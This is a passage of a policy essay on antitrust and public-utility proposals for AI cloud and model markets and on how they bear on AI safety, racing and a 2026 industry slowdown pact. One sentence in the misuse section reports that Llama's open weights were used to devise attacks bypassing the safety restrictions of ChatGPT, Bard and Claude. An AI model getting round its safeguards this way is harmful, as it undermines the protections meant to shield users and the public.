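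Ramzanali and Rajan make this the central case in their argument for a neutrality rule. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships", and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase never closed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf.

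Separating cloud computing from models would not have helped Windsurf, because Anthropic could cut off access to its own model without owning a cloud. Separating models from applications, one layer higher, would have taken Claude Code away from Anthropic and so removed one motive for the cutoff. It would also have stopped OpenAI from buying Windsurf and would have split ChatGPT from the GPT models. An interoperability rule would probably have done little, because Windsurf already offered other companies' models but many of its users wanted Claude.

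A nondiscrimination rule for models might have worked. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft law forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated" customers, in wording based on the Communications Act of 1934. The ban covers price, access, speed and reliability. The provider's own applications count as customers, as do companies it invests in or partners with. A provider could still sell different levels of service at different prices and refuse to serve foreign adversaries. Ramzanali and Rajan also intend exceptions for fraud and security risks.

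Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off under such a rule. They are probably right, since the draft has no exception for customers that a competitor is about to buy. But Anthropic could argue that a future OpenAI subsidiary was not "similarly situated" to an independent coding company, and the draft does not define that phrase. Anthropic could also say that it was short of computing power. The draft forbids a provider to favour its affiliates when supply is limited, but it has no rule for rationing among other customers. Windsurf had only five days' notice, so it would have needed an order within days. Ramzanali and Rajan leave the choice of enforcer and most details of enforcement to whoever writes the full bill.

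In a dispute reported in January 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of Claude by xAI, an AI company that accessed the model as a customer of Cursor, another coding tool. Cursor was itself Anthropic's customer. The draft bans discrimination "directly or indirectly", but it is unclear whether that wording would protect a customer's customer.

The draft is also very broad. It defines a foundation model as a component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs, and it sets no minimum size or market share. Read literally, it would cover a three-person company that sells access to a spam filter. The article justified regulation by the power of an oligopoly, but the draft would not require proof that a provider had any market power.

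Ramzanali and Rajan partly answer the objection that model providers compete too much to need such rules. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which one provider leads for a few months after a release until another overtakes it. Each temporary leader can do lasting damage to the applications that depend on it. OpenAI's share of business spending on model APIs fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, when Anthropic had 40 percent. Windsurf fits the argument fairly well, since a better model from another provider next year would not have brought back the users who left in June. But the spending figures also suggest that a provider that treats its customers badly can lose them quickly.

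### Interoperability

The U.S. Telecommunications Act of 1996 contains two examples of interoperability rules. Interconnection rules require phone companies to link their networks, so that customers of a small company can call everyone else. Number portability lets customers keep their number when they change companies, so they don't have to give all their contacts a new one.

For cloud computing, Ramzanali distinguishes portability (moving a large body of data to a new provider) from interoperability (running work across several providers at once). He gives the example of a life science company that uses Amazon's cloud, analyses its business on Azure, trains a genetic model on CoreWeave because chips are cheaper there, and later runs the model on Google's cloud. Cloud companies would have to offer portability for free and build the connections for interoperability at their own expense. An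 agency would decide from time to time which products had to work together.

For models, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API. Today a developer who has built an application on an OpenAI model may have to rewrite part of it to use a Google model. With a common API, the same request could go to either. The developer would avoid the rewriting but would still have the harder work of testing the application again, because two models may respond differently to identical instructions.

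Their most ambitious idea is to make competitors train a shared model by federated learning, a method that lets participants keep their data on their own machines:

1. A coordinator sends every participant a copy of the current model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each sends back the changed weights, but not the data.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, usually giving more influence to participants with more data, and sends out the new model for another round.

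If one company has 300 examples and ends with a value of 0.8 for some weight, and another has 100 examples and ends with 0.4, the new shared value is (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4)/400, or 0.7. Both companies then benefit from all 400 examples, and the one with more data loses its exclusive advantage.

It also has less reason to collect good data, and rivals would have to agree on one design for the model. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that personal data would raise further problems, including how to make it reliably anonymous. The idea was meant to break the feedback loop between users and model quality, but that loop matters less now than it did in 2023. Neither of Ramzanali's draft laws includes the idea.

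### Public options, cooperatives and chip subsidies

A public option for cloud computing would give researchers and companies a supplier outside the oligopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman expect it to increase competition only "marginally", but they also want it to provide affordable computing to people whose aims differ from those of private firms. They judge a public option mainly by who owns and runs the machines, and the proposed National AI Research Resource, a federal programme to give researchers computing power and data, does not clearly pass that test. The 2023 plan called for at least one large supercomputer without making clear whether it would be publicly run, and also listed commercial clouds as an option. If the government mostly buys time from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, researchers get cheaper computing but the money goes to the same three companies.

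Later Vanderbilt papers took the idea further. Sitaraman and Alex Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, combined publicly owned computing with utility-style regulation. According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Joel Dodge proposed that the president use the Defense Production Act to acquire the hardware. *After the AI Crash* (2026) recommends that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud if the investment boom collapses.

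Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, responds in *A critique of the call for public AI* that papers of this kind take the government's perspective and often rely on ideas that are six months out of date, "an eternity in the AI industry". A public cloud's equipment could also go out of date. Data centres bought after a crash might be cheap, but their chips would already be ageing, and Congress would have to keep paying for new ones.

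Cooperatives, which belong to their users, workers or producers, have less reason to overcharge because excess profit goes back to their members. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures gave some turnpike, canal and bank companies a monopoly but restricted shareholders' voting rights so that customers who owned shares held the power. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a research cloud owned by universities, nonprofits and government, or a cooperative in which people earn a stake by contributing data. They do not explain how a cooperative would raise the money to train a leading AI model.

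For chips, Narechania and Sitaraman would attach competition conditions to subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductor programmes. The government wanted at least two large clusters of advanced factories but did not require two independent companies to run them. Two clusters under one owner would reduce dependence on Taiwan but leave the market just as concentrated.

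### What "public utility" would mean

In 2026 the proposals for separation became broader. Ramzanali now wants a law like the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking. The new law would separate AI software development from physical data infrastructure but leave companies free to make deals with each other, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*. As described, it would cover model developers that own data centres for their own use, unlike his 2025 plan, which exempted them.

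In December 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a similar split (Saxena 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Her framework would also require federal charters, which resemble the licensing in Narechania and Sitaraman's 2023 working paper. The same week, Ramzanali and Lenhart called for a new expert agency in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). Such an agency would be particularly useful for the neutrality rule, because someone would have to decide what "similarly situated" means.

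In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) asks which layers of the AI stack warrant regulation and which tools suit each. He gives no mechanical test for a utility, but one feature he lists is that utilities tend to be services rather than goods. Cloud computing and access to a model through an API are both services, while a model that customers can download is closer to a good. Nvidia's chips are goods that a buyer can resell, so they fit less well than TSMC's manufacturing, which is a service to chip designers. This is a reason to apply utility rules to the cloud first and to rely more on subsidies and public investment for chips.

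The law professor Julie Cohen objects that it is unclear what "public utility" requires. Sitaraman's account partly supports her, since he says that utility regulation was never a single blueprint. He lists preventing both monopoly abuses and "destructive competition" among its goals, and regulators have often pursued the second by keeping new companies out. He also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who foresees intelligence becoming "a utility like electricity or water". Altman could mean only that people will buy it by the unit, and his comparison doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing its prices, serving its competitors or giving up ChatGPT.

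## How the approach bears on AI safety

Narechania and Sitaraman distinguish market structure from conduct harms, though they think concentration may cause some of those harms. They call structural rules "an essential complement" to the direct regulation of biased or false AI output, so a government that adopted all their proposals would still need, for example, a law against discriminatory hiring software. They also think attention to structure can make such laws work better, because it helps lawmakers decide which companies to regulate and because competition may improve the products.

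AI safety research also covers more extreme dangers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, mention the misuse of powerful systems, catastrophes caused by a system that misinterprets what people want, and humans losing their say over important decisions. Antimonopoly rules would affect these dangers too, and not always for the better, because they change who can access a powerful model and how many companies try to build one.

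### Choosing where to regulate

A harm that appears in an application may begin lower in the stack. If a hiring program is biased because its training data was biased, a rule about data processing could help every model that learns from that data. Narechania and Sitaraman apply the same reasoning to misuse. A law that made cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do could force them to screen those customers. The government could also require everyone who uses a cloud service or model to have a license, so that only people with suitable training get access.

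If 1,000 applications run on one model, a regulator can save a lot of effort by examining the model once instead of examining each application. The disadvantage is that a model provider knows less about each use. A question about a toxin may come from a hospital or from a poisoner, and the company that built the application is more likely to know which.

Liability for model providers would also do little about models that people download, because the developer never sees who uses them. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that bypassed the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. For open models, the cloud company may be the only business left to regulate, and regulating it works only when the model is too large to run on the user's own machines.

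Narechania and Sitaraman support their argument that competition improves products mostly with examples, such as the cancer-diagnosis program with no serious competitors. They also cite a working paper by Yifei Wang that finds a causal link between competition and privacy.

Variety among models may matter more for safety than the number of sellers. Vipra and Korinek warn that applications can inherit a foundation model's errors, and that people may not notice them until the applications are in use. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model misses 5 percent of a certain kind of tumour. A second opinion from a hospital with the same model would not help, because it would miss the same tumours. If the second hospital's model makes unrelated mistakes, the two together miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

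Competitors that train on the same data may make the same mistakes. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that rival companies could train a shared model by federated learning, which would make this problem worse because a flaw in that model could reach every company's customers at once.

### Equal access and dangerous customers

A duty to serve all comers could oblige a provider to serve someone planning a cyberattack. Narechania and Sitaraman say only that such duties have "limited exceptions". The later Vanderbilt proposals give more detail, but their draft laws handle the problem unevenly.

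Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a model provider may turn away terrorists and criminal groups, and may slow down service to known spammers. Their draft lets providers refuse companies controlled by a foreign adversary and anyone on the government's sanctions, export-control or security lists. To refuse a dangerous customer who is on no list, a provider would have to argue that its refusal was not "unjust or unreasonable". A court would probably accept that argument if the customer had been trying to write malware.

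Another clause seems intended to settle this, but its wording is faulty. It provides that nothing in the law shall "require" a provider to protect against malicious or illegal activity. Providers need permission to prevent misuse, but read literally, the clause only frees them from a duty to prevent it. This is presumably a drafting error and would be easy to fix.

Ramzanali's cloud proposal has a larger gap. His summary limits the equal-treatment rule to customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use", but the draft bill leaves those words out and has no safety exception. To treat a suspected criminal differently, a cloud company would have to argue that the person was not "similarly situated" to its other customers.

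The cloud bill includes identity checks like those banks perform to prevent money laundering. It would order the Commerce Department to finalise a January 2024 rule that makes infrastructure cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, but not their American ones. Ramzanali would also delete the rule's requirement to report the training of large AI models. Civil society groups had criticised that requirement as hard to administer and unsupported by proven risks.

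| Issue | Model draft (Ramzanali and Rajan) | Cloud draft (Ramzanali) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers under a foreign adversary's control | Provider may refuse them | No exception, though other laws such as sanctions still apply |
| Other dangerous customers | Provider may refuse if that is not "unjust or unreasonable" | Provider may refuse only if they are not "similarly situated" |
| Identity checks | None | Foreign customers only |
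| Published policy on refusals | Required | Required |

Deleting the reports seems like a mistake from a safety point of view. An identity check shows who is renting the chips, but not whether they are training a dangerous model. Deleting them is also odd because the article suggests that the cloud is a good place to control misuse.

Broad exceptions also carry a risk, because a provider could cite safety when it really wants to hurt a competitor. Anthropic explained its treatment of Windsurf partly by citing its own limited capacity, and another company could as easily cite a security concern. A provider may sometimes have both motives. Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which could give them an advantage over their rivals. Releasing a model to a few customers first can also be a sensible precaution.

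One possible compromise would let a provider suspend a customer immediately, but require it to justify the decision to a regulator and to apply the same test to its own applications. This is an inference from the antimonopoly position, not a proposal in the article or the two drafts. The compromise would need a regulator that understands both competition and security.

### Competition and racing

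Some people who worry about AI safety would prefer fewer developers. According to Vipra and Korinek, competition may lead companies to skimp on safety research and develop dangerous capabilities faster than society can prepare for them. They write that in that situation, a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be better than "breakneck competition". They add that safety researchers have argued a small number of developers is easier to monitor.

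Senior employees of several leading AI laboratories have described the pressure too. In July 2026 they signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as reported by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development.

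In a made-up example of this pressure, customers spend $12 billion a year on AI models, and a company's safety team wants one more month to test a new one. A monopolist that waits loses at most a month's sales, or $1 billion. A company that splits the market equally with one rival earns only $500 million a month, but it loses $3 billion if the delay drives away all its customers for six months.

Concentration has dangers of its own. Vipra and Korinek point out that a few companies with monopoly profits could afford larger models and use their buying power to corner the supply of chips and talent. Progress might then be faster than in a competitive market. Rich companies could also lobby more effectively against safety rules. It is therefore hard to say in general whether a more concentrated market would be safer.

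Vipra and Korinek propose a two-part policy in response. Antitrust authorities would keep the market "contestable", meaning that new companies could realistically enter it, by watching for predatory pricing, harmful acquisitions and abuses of vertical integration. They would break companies up only as a last resort. Regulators would hold the most capable models to safety and quality standards, with audits, public disclosures and possibly licences. Leading AI developers might also have to spend money on safety research in proportion to their risks, an idea taken from the rule that large banks must hold capital in proportion to theirs.

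This is a good answer to the racing objection if the standards are strict enough. If every company has to complete the month of testing, nobody gains a lead by skipping it. Vipra and Korinek justify the standards partly by claiming that the best models tend towards natural monopoly. That claim now looks doubtful, but the case for safety standards doesn't depend on it. A serious accident would hurt many people who aren't the company's customers, so a company has too little reason to prevent one, whether or not it has competitors.

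The frontier already has about four companies, so some racing would continue even if governments rejected every antimonopoly proposal. Each proposal would affect the race differently. A common API could intensify it, because customers could leave as soon as a rival released a better model. Separating clouds from models might slow Google, since its model business would lose privileged access to Google's data centres. A public cloud would support more developers, but probably few at the frontier.

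Rules on price and access for the existing cloud companies seem easiest to combine with safety because they restrain powerful companies without adding to the number a safety regulator has to watch. A cloud market with dozens of large sellers would be more competitive, but screening users would be harder. These are inferences from how the tools work, since Narechania and Sitaraman present the tools as remedies for market power.

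### Safety rules and smaller companies

In a footnote, Narechania and Sitaraman concede that screening and licensing duties might raise barriers to entry. Compliance costs are mostly fixed, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Hypothetically, if a safety rule cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 percent of it and a company with $50 million would pay 20 percent. Vipra and Korinek say that such burdens can entrench monopolies. They also advise regulators to judge the trade-off between safety and concentration for themselves, since OpenAI has called for regulation while selling its products as fast as it can.

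Laws usually protect small companies with a size threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Even for a company just above the threshold, the hypothetical $10 million cost would be only about 2 percent of revenue.

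But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with rich investors and no product has no revenue, and DeepSeek's low reported training cost for V3 suggests that a fairly small company could produce a capable model.

A threshold based on capability would fit the danger better, but it has to be either relative or fixed. If the law covers only models close to the current leaders, a model is no longer covered once better ones appear, though it can still do the same damage. A fixed test avoids this problem but will bring in smaller and smaller companies as training costs fall. The fixed test is probably still the safer choice, and the government could reduce the burden by running the tests itself at no charge. That would extend the authors' support for public options to a service they do not mention.

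### Agreements to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down so that safety measures could improve. Huamani reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei expected antitrust problems and wanted the US government to mediate "or at least enable" the companies' talks.

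Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. A waiver from Washington would not settle the matter everywhere, because companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, which makes subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's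 *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that four executives expressed the same opinion. If they can, the companies may struggle to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

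Antitrust specialists are debating whether AI companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) weighed whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing law or requires clearer guidance from the agencies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

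Whether cooperation between the companies harms customers depends largely on what they discuss. If they share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, each can still release whatever it likes, and customers lose nothing. If they agree on a release date or a limit on capability, customers get a worse product than they otherwise would, at least in the short run. A waiver would matter most for this second kind of agreement, but self-interest is also hardest to rule out there, because companies that agree to slow development can save money on research and keep charging the same prices.

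Narechania and Sitaraman wrote before this dispute, but they criticise self-regulation. They cite Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, for the view that it lets an industry write norms around its "collective private interests". This suggests they would prefer a public rule to a private pact. Ramzanali and Rajan also doubt voluntary promises of neutrality, because self-regulation often fails to uncover violations. A promise to slow down would have the same weakness, since each company would gain by secretly breaking it.

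A public regulator could remove the need for private agreements about pace by requiring every developer to pass the same tests before a release. The subscribers' lawsuit does not prevent companies from asking for such a rule. But the regulator would depend on the companies for much of its technical knowledge, so they would still have to talk to one another, preferably with officials present. An American rule also would not stop development in China, and a new agency could take years to create. Until then, the antitrust authorities could issue guidance on which safety talks are lawful, without exempting companies from the law.
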